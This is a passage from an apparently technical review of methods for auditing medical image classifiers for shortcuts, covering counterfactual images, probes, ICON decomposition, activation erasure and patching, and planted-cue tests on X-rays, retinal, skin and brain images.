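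This method gives better pictures but a less direct explanation, because the lesions became visible only with the robust classifier's help and so partly show what that network responds to. If a hospital runs the ordinary classifier, the faint changes may explain it more faithfully, even though they are useless to a clinician. The method also needs labelled images to train the robust classifier, and a hospital that bought its product may not have them.

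### Do the images convince clinicians?

Ilanchezian and colleagues showed six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers sets of three retinal photographs, two real and one generated, for up to 20 seconds. When a diffusion model had generated the image, the participants picked it out 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The ophthalmologists spotted images from an older method, which has no separate generator, 90% of the time. For cross-sectional scans of the retina, experts recognised the diffusion model's images more often than chance.

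In a second study, five ophthalmologists checked 20 real and 20 generated photographs for retinopathy that needed a referral. They graded 81% of the real ones and 78% of the generated ones correctly. The researchers had chosen generated images that most participants in the first study took for real, so the result applies to the generator's most convincing images. The sample was also small, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.41 to 1.65, is compatible with a true accuracy on generated images as low as about 64%.

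This test favours plausible counterfactuals and can penalise faithful ones. If a classifier relied on a camera artefact, a faithful counterfactual would add the artefact and leave the retina healthy. The ophthalmologists would then grade the image as healthy, which would count as an error.

Newer evaluations also focus on realism. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 generated and 30 real healthy mammograms without knowing which were which. The radiologist often gave both kinds middling scores of 2 or 3, so a generated image's rating is hard to interpret without ratings of real images for comparison. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) leaves the question of whether clinicians find its images useful for auditing a classifier to future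 work.

### What radiologists learned from the videos

Cohen and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals help radiologists judge a classifier's predictions. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, assessed 240 chest X-rays on which a DenseNet-121 had predicted one of six findings. Half of these predictions were false positives. The radiologists saw each X-ray once with three gradient-based heat maps and once with the latent-shift video and a map of the changes. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

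A good explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in false alarms. Compared with the heat maps, the video raised confidence by 0.15 points for correct predictions (p = 0.01) and by 0.04 points for false alarms (p = 0.57), so the gap in confidence between them widened by only 0.11 points. Cohen and colleagues say the results raise concerns about overconfidence, but that some of the labels may have been wrong.

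*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) breaks down the same results by type of finding. Masses showed the largest benefit, with confidence up by 0.25 for correct predictions and down by 0.15 for false alarms. Each figure comes from 40 ratings. If ratings for masses vary as much as the rest, the standard error is about 0.16, so the best of six results could easily be due to chance.

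A single case is more persuasive than these averages. The classifier had mistaken a port (a device implanted under the skin for giving drugs) for a mass. The video lowered the mass score by shrinking the port, which made the mistake obvious. One radiologist also became sure that the classifier sometimes reported pneumothorax only because there was a chest tube. The other noticed that the changes often affected the edges of an abnormality, or even the opposite lung.

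### Auditing five skin classifiers

To study how classifiers behave across many images, DeGrave and colleagues audited five networks, including the two phone apps, that separate melanomas from harmless lookalikes. For each image, the generator drew a more benign and a more malignant version, and the dermatologists compared these two with each other. Any marks that the generator adds to everything it draws appear in both versions, so they don't show up as differences.

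The audit used 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument. With one pair per image for each of the five classifiers, there were 960 pairs. Two dermatologists examined every pair without knowing which classifier it came from or which version was meant to look malignant. They chose the image more likely to show a melanoma and described the differences, at first in their own words and later using a list compiled from those descriptions. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

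The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. It usually went with the malignant version, as in clinical practice. The exception was the academic classifier ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had not been trained on. Other differences had little to do with the lesion. In dermoscopic images, hair on the surrounding skin usually went with the benign version. A pinker background pushed some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant".

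The dermatologists agreed best with Scanoma, one of the phone apps, although other classifiers were more accurate. How often they noticed a property is also a poor measure of its effect on the score, because a subtle change may have a large effect without being noticed, and a property that few patients have will rarely appear. The team had removed images that any of the five generators failed to alter convincingly, and the classifiers may behave differently on those.

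### Hypotheses from expert panels

Lang and colleagues showed StylEx attributes to panels of clinicians, engineers and social scientists. The panels discussed eight tasks on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and photographs of the outside of the eye. For each attribute, they saw five animated examples and the changes in the score. The clinicians first described what changed, then the others added their own explanations, and the panel discussed them all.

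Some attributes matched textbook signs, such as an enlarged left ventricle in abnormal X-rays and spoke-like opacities in cataracts. Others pointed to how the data were collected. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin. The network also predicted sex, and the same change raised its estimate that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier had picked up a confounder.

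The panel could also check a hypothesis against the data. A white ring around the cornea and high blood sugar both become more common with age, yet a thicker ring lowered the predicted chance of high blood sugar. The patients came from a screening programme that referred the sickest elsewhere, so the older patients who remained tended to be healthier. Plots by age supported this explanation.

Not every attribute led to a hypothesis, because the experts sometimes saw a change clearly but could not describe or explain it. An expert had also selected the attributes for discussion, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible, which could remove the odd cues that an audit should find. In one passage of the paper, overexposure makes an X-ray look abnormal to the classifier, but in two others underexposure does. Lang and colleagues present the method as a way to study classifiers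 and datasets, and warn that it may not explain an individual prediction.

### When two findings change together

All these studies assume that the generator alters only what changes the classifier's output. In *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022) point out that many different images can reach the same target score, so a method can easily introduce irrelevant changes. They consider this risk greatest when the classifier is poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities do not match how often the disease is present.

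Findings that occur together are a common cause. Suppose most patients with an enlarged heart in the generator's training data also have a pacemaker. A single number u in the code may then control both, so that raising it widens the heart and adds wires. By the chain rule, the gradient that latent shift follows is

∂f/∂u = (∂f/∂width × ∂width/∂u) + (∂f/∂wires × ∂wires/∂u)

If the classifier depends only on the width of the heart, the second product is zero. The first is positive, so the program lowers u to lower the score, which shrinks the heart and also removes the wires. If the classifier depends only on the wires, the first product is zero, but the program still lowers u and draws the same pictures, so a reader could not tell the two classifiers apart.

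The generator's training objective can cause the same problem. DeGrave and colleagues showed this by training a melanoma classifier on ordinary images, then adding a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training set. The classifier had never seen a dot, so it was unlikely to depend on one. In the earlier version of the method, the discriminator compares a generated image with real images that have the same score. High-scoring images mostly had the dot, so the generator learned to change the dot as well as the lesion. An auditor would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used the dot.

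In their own version, the discriminator compares generated images with all real images, whatever their score, and the generator left the dot alone. This is good evidence for the change, but a discriminator could still learn that a melanoma without a dot never occurs among the real images, and penalise it. DeGrave and colleagues also say that their generators may mix up lighting and skin tone. The malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, and the images cannot show whether the classifiers responded to lighting or to skin tone.

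The most direct check is to change one property without the generator. Colour is easy to alter with a formula, so DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and scored them again. DeepDerm, another academic classifier, scored pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. Most of the other properties the dermatologists noted, such as an irregular pigment network, have no comparable formula, so the evidence for those still depends on the generator.

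## Whether the classifier uses what the interpreter can read

Counterfactual images change the classifier's input and show how its score responds. Researchers usually skip this step for interpreters that read the activations, such as the hip-fracture sentence writer or a probe for a single finding. They assume that if a finding can be decoded from a layer, it plays a part in the decision.

A probe can partly predict a property from a layer that encodes only something correlated with it. Suppose a layer encodes only the patient's sex, and body mass index (BMI) has a correlation of 0.6 with sex in the test images. The best linear probe for BMI then predicts one value for all men and another for all women, which explains 0.6² = 36% of the variance in BMI. A thin woman and a heavy woman have identical activations in this layer, so no later layer can tell them apart, and the probe's result is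 not evidence that the network measures body fat. Testing the probe on women alone would reveal this, because it would explain none of the variance in their BMI.

In other cases the layer encodes the property but the head doesn't use it, as might happen with displacement in the hip-fracture classifier. Detecting the first problem requires looking at related properties together, whereas for the second we need to find out what the rest of the network does with the layer's output.

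### Sex and race in chest X-ray classifiers

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reported that networks can recognise patients' race from chest X-rays, which radiologists do not learn to do. New heads trained on frozen disease classifiers could also predict race, from which the study concluded that such classifiers probably use cues related to race in their diagnoses.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) dispute this conclusion in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. They give the example of a network that sorts objects by colour. Suppose it computes two features, and colour depends on their sum while shape depends on their difference. A new head could then read shape perfectly from the same features, although shape has no effect on the colour decision. They compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity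 but unknown specificity.

They then trained new heads to predict race on four frozen networks, using CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The table gives the AUROC for telling each racial group from the other two.

| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease classifier trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease classifier trained only on White patients | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
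| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network for everyday photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it cannot have learned to recognise race from one, yet the probe predicted race as well from this network as from the disease classifiers. The results for sex were similar, with an AUROC above 0.90 even for a disease classifier trained only on men.

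Glocker and colleagues also plotted the main directions of variation in the representation. In the ordinary disease classifier, X-rays with and without disease separated clearly, but neither the representation nor the logits showed an obvious pattern by sex or race. They then trained another network to predict disease, sex and race together. Sex was the largest source of variation in its representation, ahead of disease, and race was also clearly visible. Its disease logits still showed no obvious pattern by sex or race.

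But a plot can hide a small effect. The published version of the study, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, includes statistical tests, and the ordinary classifier's logits for pleural effusion differed between Black and White patients (p = 0.00025). The classifier also detected 72% of Black patients' effusions and 78% of White patients' effusions, on test images balanced for race, age and disease prevalence. These differences make the clean-looking plots less reassuring, but they do not prove that the classifier uses race, because errors in the labels could also cause them.

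*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that classifiers for chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images all encoded age, race and sex, and argued that this encoding leads to unequal performance between groups. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested this link directly by training 125 versions of a classifier for pleural effusion, each with an extra head for age that strengthened or weakened the age information in the encoder. They then checked whether versions that encoded more age information performed less evenly across ages.

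How closely age information tracked unfairness depended on the training data. The rank correlation between them was 0.22 with the original data and rose to 0.67 when the researchers selected training images so that patients with effusion were about 11 years older than the rest. It was not significant when they balanced the ages. Among versions of the classifier that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life after balanced training and by 47% after biased training. How strongly a network encodes a property is therefore a poor guide to the harm the network does. But this test requires retraining the classifier many times, so a hospital can't use it to audit a product it has bought.

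### Hip fractures on balanced test sets

A simpler check is to select test images in which the suspected cue no longer predicts the disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) did this with 23,602 hip X-rays in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. They used a network trained on everyday photographs to turn each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, then fitted regressions to predict fracture and 19 other variables from those numbers.

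All 20 predictions were better than chance. The AUROC was 1.00 for identifying the scanner model and 0.79 for whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority, compared with 0.78 for fracture. Such hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the X-ray did not improve the prediction.

To find out whether the fracture classifier relied on these variables, Badgeley and colleagues built test sets with 207 X-rays showing a fracture and about as many without one. For each successive set, they chose X-rays without a fracture that resembled the fracture X-rays in more respects.

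| What the two groups had in common | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including BMI, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| All patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

When X-rays with and without a fracture were matched on all the recorded details, the classifier did no better than guessing. According to the study's 2018 preprint by Badgeley and colleagues, it still detected 74% of the fractures, but the share of healthy hips it correctly cleared fell from 77% to 37%, with false alarms for 128 of the 204 X-rays without a fracture.

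This is much stronger evidence than the AUROC of 1.00 for predicting the scanner model, which showed only that the information was available. But it doesn't identify which variables the classifier relied on. Matching might also select healthy hips that are harder to read, but matching on age and sex alone made almost no difference.

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on the classifier for which Gale and colleagues had built their sentence writer. Its AUROC was 0.99 on both the random and the fully matched test sets, which suggests that it detects the fracture itself. However, fewer variables were available for matching, and this kind of test cannot rule out cues that nobody recorded.

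### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Probes examine one property at a time, which is why BMI gets credit for sex in the opening example. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, consider all the concepts together. Their method, ICON (independent canonical concepts), needs a few hundred images that were not used in training, with labels for every concept. For each layer, it works as follows:

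1. It rescales every activation and every concept to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The true diagnosis joins the list as an extra concept.
2. Using a technique called partial least squares, it finds a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the concepts that vary together as much as possible. It subtracts this pair from the data and searches again, until a new pair adds less than 1%.
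3. For each pair, it ranks the concepts by the size of their weights and adds them one by one to a regression that predicts the sum of activations. Each concept gets credit only for variance that the earlier ones did not explain.
4. It adds up the credits across all pairs and divides them by the layer's total variance.

As a formula, the share of concept k is

Imp(k) = (sum over all pairs i of ‖γᵢ‖² × ΔSSᵢₖ) / Var(H)

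Here γᵢ measures how strongly each activation follows the activation sum of pair i, ΔSSᵢₖ is the extra variance credited to concept k, and Var(H) is the total variance of the layer. All the concepts' shares and the unexplained share add up to 1.

In the example, sex has the larger weight, so it enters the regression first and explains everything. BMI then adds nothing and gets a share of zero. The diagnosis is on the list for a similar reason. It receives the share that would otherwise go to concepts that merely accompany the disease, and it serves as a proxy for signs of disease that are not on the list.

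The order matters most when two correlated concepts both affect the layer. Suppose an activation is the sum of sex and BMI in equal parts, again with a correlation of 0.6. Whichever enters first explains 80% of the variance and leaves 20% for the other. Since their weights are equal, chance differences between samples determine which one looks four times as important. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that no method can divide shared variance uniquely. They chose this rule because it reduces false alarms, but it can hide a real influence behind a stronger one. It could attribute much of a shortcut's influence to the diagnosis if the shortcut closely follows the diagnosis.

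They tested ICON on computer-drawn images with 100 concepts, only 15 of which affected the images. Another 60 were correlated with one of those 15 but had no effect themselves, and the remaining 25 also had no effect, so a correct method would assign zero importance to these 85 concepts. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 of the concepts. The error is the fraction of total importance that a method assigned to the wrong concepts.

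In the two hidden layers, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, while the best of seven other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. For the logit, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). The correlated concepts explain much of the difference. When their correlation with a real concept rose from 0 to 0.6, their importance according to probes increased 8- to 12-fold, while their importance according to ICON increased by at most a fifth.

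ICON clearly produces fewer false alarms here, but an error of 0.34 is still large. The simulation also suits ICON's rule. The 15 concepts that affected the images were independent, so the simulation hardly tested the case where the rule is most arbitrary, when two correlated concepts both matter. Rane and colleagues add that some of the probes' error arises because the probes' scores are not shares of variance.

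### An artefact that the network had never seen

For a more realistic test, Rane and colleagues pasted an artificial microscope-lens artefact into photographs of skin lesions. They trained ten networks, with the artefact in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images. They then audited the network trained without the artefact, using test images in which it became increasingly common among melanomas.

This network could not have learned the artefact as a shortcut. The linear probe still assigned the artefact up to 12% of the total importance, and this score rose as the artefact became more correlated with melanoma in the test images. ICON assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers. In a similar test with a timestamp absent from all training images, the score from TCAV, which uses concept vectors, ranged from 0.5% to 11% across similar sets of test images, while ICON's score again stayed below 1%.

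Rane and colleagues treat the correct importance as zero in these tests. This assumption is reasonable, but it may be wrong, because a network can respond to an unfamiliar object without having learned to use it. Pasting the artefact into ordinary images and recording the change in the logits would show whether the network responds to it.

In the networks trained with the artefact, its ICON share in the logits rose with the accuracy they gained from it, reaching 43%. Early layers encoded the artefact whether or not the network had trained with it, as expected of something visible in the image. In the network trained without it, the artefact disappeared from the later layers, but in a network trained with it in 40% of melanomas, it remained through to the logits.

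However, the 43% is a share of only the explained variance. In two of the networks, the concepts and diagnoses left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained in every hidden layer the researchers examined, and 42–55% in the logits. ICON can show that a listed artefact is important, but it doesn't explain most of what these networks compute.

### Sex and age in brain scans

Rane and colleagues also trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from brain MRI scans of middle-aged and older people. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe gave high scores to sex, several health-related variables and binge drinking itself, so it was unclear whether the network had found a real sign of heavy drinking. Of the 30 concepts, ICON attributed the largest share of the logit to sex and almost none to binge drinking.

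The researchers then trained the same type of network on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. The remaining 3.3 points above chance might still reflect a weak sign of drinking. The correlation between sex and binge drinking in the first sample, about 0.23, also supports ICON's result. If that sample had about as many men as women and about as many binge drinkers as other participants, guessing from sex alone would have been right about 61.5% of the time, slightly more often than the network. The retraining shows how little else there was to learn from the scans, but it doesn't directly show what the first network used.

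Another network predicted people's age from their brain scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope that the brain-age gap, the difference between predicted and actual age, indicates how fast disease is ageing the brain. The probe's top concept after age was employment status, since retired people are older. But ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the prediction to age and less than 1% to the other concepts.

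The results of two further tests mostly match ICON's. For six of the eight highest-ranked concepts, Rane and colleagues could build a test set in which the concept no longer correlated with age, and the error did not change significantly on any of these sets. In a more sensitive statistical test, the prediction depended slightly on three concepts even after accounting for age, and these were ICON's top three. Employment status was not among them, but it was one of the two concepts for which they could not build such a test set.

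Rane and colleagues conclude that the network has no substantial shortcut among the listed concepts. But the unexplained share was about 22%, and because age explains nearly all the rest, this 22% is roughly the brain-age gap. ICON therefore explains almost none of the part of the prediction that researchers want to use, since they already know each person's age.

ICON cannot distinguish unexplained variance caused by a missing concept from variance caused by a concept that the layer encodes non-linearly. The method is also purely observational, and a concept can account for a large share of a hidden layer's variance without affecting the score. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend confirming the results with targeted tests.

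### Erasing a direction

A stronger test is to change the activations and run the rest of the frozen classifier on the result. The simplest change is to erase the direction that stands for a property. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, then

h′ = h − (h · v)v

With a linear head w, erasing the direction v lowers the logit by (h · v)(w · v). In the bottleneck example, the activations h were (2, 1), the vector v for haemorrhages was (0.8, 0.6) and the haemorrhage score h · v was 2.2. Erasing the direction leaves activations of (0.24, −0.32). A head with weights (0.5, −0.2) gives a logit of 0.80 before the erasure and 0.18 after it. A head with weights (0.6, −0.8) gives 0.40 both times. A probe would give the same haemorrhage score for both classifiers, but only the first uses it.

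In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) erased 24 patient characteristics, one at a time, from the representations of 230,697 chest X-rays in six frozen encoders. After each erasure, they trained new linear heads for ten findings and measured how far the AUROC fell.

| Characteristic | AUROC for decoding it | Average fall in AUROC for the findings |
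|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Erasing the most decodable of the three characteristics reduced performance the least. The strength of a characteristic's association with a finding in the patients' records predicted the fall in performance much better than how well a probe could decode the characteristic. Erasing race barely changed the performance gap between racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070, which is evidence against the view that encoding race causes the gap.

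Because the researchers retrained the heads, the fall measures whether the erased information was replaceable, not whether an existing head used it. A head that relied heavily on sex might lose nothing after retraining if other activations could take over. An audit of a deployed classifier therefore has to keep the classifier's original head. The erasure also removed only linear information, and a small non-linear network could still decode sex from what remained, with an AUROC of 0.97. The direction for heart failure probably includes an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, which a classifier is supposed to use.

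Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Adversarial Probing of Clinical Covariates for Prostate MRI Grading*, also retrain the encoder. Their network learns to grade prostate cancer from MRI scans while making one clinical variable hard to decode. Hiding prostate size lowered the AUROC from 0.676 to 0.600, and hiding the level of PSA, a blood marker, lowered it to 0.657. Hiding age or alcohol use raised it by 0.012 and 0.014, respectively, which they interpret as the removal of misleading information.

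Both falls in AUROC are convincing because they also appeared, though smaller, in patients from a separate study. The rises are less convincing. Hiding any of the other ten variables raised the AUROC at least slightly, even when the variable was the radiologist's own score for suspected cancer. Most of these rises were not significant, but the pattern suggests that the extra training task may itself help a little. Hiding a random variable would measure that effect. The results also apply to newly trained networks, not the original one.

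### Copying activations between images

Activation patching avoids retraining. The analyst runs two images through the frozen network, copies some activations from the first run into the second at a chosen layer, and lets the second run finish. If its output moves towards that of the first image, the copied activations influence the result.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with linear probes in a vision transformer that counts black squares and rectangles. For patching, they took pairs of images, such as one with objects A and B and another with only A, and copied activations between them, either at a single location or in the summary vector the network uses to make its prediction.

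In the middle layers, the probes recovered little about the total count from the activations at an object's location. Yet when Huang and Chang copied object A's activations from the two-object image into the one-object image, the prediction changed from 1 to 2, even though both images contained A. In the final layers, the probes recovered the count from the same locations with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations had no effect.

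Probes could read the count from the summary vector with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but the prediction changed only when the vector was replaced in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still writing information from the image locations into the vector, which would overwrite anything the analyst had copied there.

The experiment covers 20 image pairs and one network trained on an artificial task, so it doesn't show how often such mismatches occur in medical classifiers. It does show that they can occur in both directions. A linear probe can score poorly on activations that change the network's answer, although Glocker and colleagues treat successful decoding as a necessary condition for use.

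A network may still use a piece of information even if patching it has no effect. If several locations hold the same count, replacing it in one may change nothing because the network can still use the copies in the others. Signs of a portable scanner could likewise be spread across a whole chest X-ray, so the analyst might need to replace many of the classifier's activations together to see an effect.

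### When the edit creates an impossible patient

Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the activations instead of removing or copying anything, so its effects are only as specific as the vector. Rane and colleagues describe an experiment on photographs of faces where neckties and beards appeared almost only in pictures of men. The vectors for neckties and beards were nearly parallel, so steering an image generator towards neckties also added facial hair. The same problem occurs when a generator changes the heart and the pacemaker wires together.

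Edits can also produce combinations of activations that never occur with real images. Suppose two activations, a₁ and a₂, are equal for every real X-ray, and a later unit computes max(0, a₁ − a₂ − 0.5). This unit outputs zero for every patient. If an analyst steers the activations from (1, 1) to (2, 1), it outputs 0.5 and may change the diagnosis. The edit causes this change through a unit that no patient's X-ray would activate, so the analyst could wrongly conclude that the classifier depends on the first activation in normal use.

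The haemorrhage example has this problem too. Erasing the direction left an activation of −0.32, which no X-ray could produce in a DenseNet because its final grids contain no negative values. The effect on a linear head is still simple to calculate, but if the direction were erased at an earlier layer, the later layers would have to process an input unlike any in training. Patching reduces the problem by using activations from real images, but the combination of two patients' activations may still be one that no real image produces.

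An analyst can reduce the risk by setting the haemorrhage score to its average among patients without haemorrhages instead of to zero, and by checking that the edited activations lie close to those of real scans. The analyst can also make edits of the same size in random directions. If these change the diagnosis just as often, the original edit probably changed it by disturbing the activations, not by removing information about the haemorrhage.

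## Whether explanations reveal planted shortcuts

Testing an explanation is difficult when nobody knows what the classifier relies on. Researchers can get around this by planting a shortcut. They add a false cue, such as a hospital's tag, to the training images of one class, confirm that the classifier has learned to use it, and then check whether an explanation reveals it. Rane and colleagues did this with the lens artefact they pasted into melanoma photographs.

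### A clean and a contaminated classifier

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran such tests on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. For the hand classifier, which estimates the stage of bone development, they planted a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of children before puberty.

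They used a spurious score to measure how much a classifier relied on a cue. They took images that lacked the cue and that the classifier did not assign to the contaminated class, added the cue, and calculated the share that switched to that class. They counted a classifier as contaminated if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

The test needs the clean classifier because a method that highlights every tag would look perfect on the contaminated classifier without revealing what either classifier uses.

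Adebayo and colleagues compared each heat map with a reference map that marks only the cue. On their measure of visual similarity, 0.2–0.4 is weak, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives their results for hand X-rays and the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Contaminated classifier's map and the reference (image with tag) | Clean classifier's map and the reference (image with tag) | The two classifiers' maps (image without tag) |
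|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

All four methods marked the tag when the classifier relied on it, but they also marked it to a fair extent when the classifier did not. On knee X-rays, SmoothGrad scored 0.49 for the contaminated classifier and 0.48 for the clean one, so its maps barely distinguished the two. Some of these apparent false alarms may be faithful, since a tag can shift a clean classifier's logits without changing its diagnosis. But an auditor with one classifier and one map could not tell whether the classifier relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

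### Suspected and unsuspected cues

The last column of the table simulates an audit by someone who doesn't know about the tag and inspects images without it. A map cannot highlight an absent tag, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give no warning in this situation.

However, three of the four methods produced quite different maps for the two classifiers. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to their paper, finds that explanations often contain a lot of information about a network's reliance on an artefact, but in a form that people often cannot perceive. An auditor would also struggle to use these differences. There is usually no clean classifier to compare with, and even two clean classifiers would not give identical maps if they were trained from different random starts.

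TCAV had a similar weakness. It detected the tag or the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for those cues specifically, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, the rankings for the clean and contaminated classifiers were statistically indistinguishable. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a false cue.

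| Explanation | Clean, no warning | Contaminated, no warning | Clean, with warning | Contaminated, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the contaminated classifier, with a median rating of 2. Without a warning, the SmoothGrad and TCAV groups still rated it a point lower than the clean classifier, so the explanations may have raised some doubt, but not enough to stop deployment. The participants were not clinicians, and most people probably find it easier to judge a dog classifier than an X-ray classifier.

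The spurious score is a better test than any of these explanations when the auditor already suspects a cue and can add it to an image. Adding a tag to 200 X-rays and counting the changed diagnoses requires only the classifier's outputs, and the result is easy to interpret. Explanations would be most useful for cues that nobody suspects, but they performed worst on those cues.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a way to search for shortcuts without naming them in advance. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on a chest X-ray encoder and keeps the 120 features that best separate X-rays with and without pneumothorax. A language model scores how likely each feature is to be a false cue, without access to any labels for chest drains. One version of the prompt asks about tubes and drains, and another asks only whether the feature marks something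 that is not itself evidence of the disease. The second prompt is closer to a real audit, but the chest drain is one of the best-known shortcuts in the field, so the language model was probably trained on text about it. Finding it would therefore be weak evidence that the method could find a cue nobody has described.

### Post-hoc methods and a classifier built to be interpretable

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted three cues in chest X-rays from CheXpert: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanting strip that hides the bottom of the image. They added a cue to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the training images with cardiomegaly, and to the same share in the test set. The AUROC rose with contamination and was almost 1 at 100%, so the most contaminated classifier looked best from the test results alone.

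They applied five post-hoc methods to a ResNet-50 and compared them with Attri-Net, a classifier built to be interpretable. Attri-Net generates a map of the evidence for each disease and makes its diagnosis from these maps with logistic regression. One measure is the share of the cue's pixels that are among the 10% most highlighted in the image. A random map would score about 0.1. The other is how much the explanation changes when the cue is added.

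SHAP and Attri-Net did best overall. SHAP was very good at finding the tag but struggled with the bright lines. Sun and colleagues attribute this to SHAP scoring whole patches of the image, because one patch can cover a small tag completely. Attri-Net was the only method to show the lines in a form people could easily interpret. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation did poorly.

Guided Backpropagation marked the cue about equally whether or not the training data had contained it, which agrees with the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found. But Sun and colleagues counted only images whose diagnosis flipped when they added the cue. In those images, even the classifier trained without the cue had responded to it, so highlighting it was not necessarily a mistake. This filter also makes the test easier for every method, because it excludes images in which the cue changed the score without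 changing the diagnosis.

The comparison with Attri-Net helps a developer choose what to build, but it does not help a hospital audit a ResNet-50 it already owns. In a follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), the researchers planted the tag "CXR-ROOM1" in X-rays with cardiomegaly, and the text was legible in the image that summarises the classifier's evidence for that disease. It was also faintly visible in the image for edema, although they had not planted it for that disease. An auditor could spot the tag without already suspecting one, though a tag whose position varied between X-rays would probably blur in such a summary.

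### A green dot on a single axis

Huang and colleagues planted a green dot in skin images to test DDxBasis, whose logits are exact sums over a few axes. In the stronger version of the test, the dot appeared at a random position in 90% of melanomas and 5% of other lesions. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 25.1 points lower on test images with the dot on other lesions than on those with the dot on melanomas.

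One end of one axis carried 83% of the evidence for melanoma that came from the dot. Removing this axis, by replacing its contribution with the average over the training images, raised accuracy on the misleading images from 58.1% to 78.0%. Removing the best other axis lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. When the dot was smaller and less strongly linked to melanoma, removing that first axis raised accuracy from 75.3% to 80.5%.

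This is stronger evidence than a heat map that overlaps the dot, because it shows that the part of the score labelled as the shortcut caused errors. But the repair was incomplete, since a classifier trained without the dot scored 84.9% on the same kind of images. To find the axis, Huang and colleagues added the dot to images and recorded which contribution rose, a method that requires knowing about the dot. A vision-language model named that end of the axis "a green dot", but the phrase was on the list it chose from. An auditor who did not know about the dot could still feasibly look through typical images for all 12 ends of the six axes. This is much easier than searching the 144 underlying concepts, where 80% of the dot's evidence was spread over 12 concepts.

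They then looked for real shortcuts by checking whether any axis mainly tracked a variable in the dataset's records. Two of the six chest X-ray axes tracked the view, which is the direction the beam passes through the patient. The standard direction is back to front, but front to back is common for very sick patients X-rayed at the bedside. To see whether the classifier relied on the view, they tested it on diseased X-rays from one view and healthy X-rays from the other. The AUROC was 0.881 when the diseased X-rays came from the view in which the finding is more common, and 0.656 when they came from the other.

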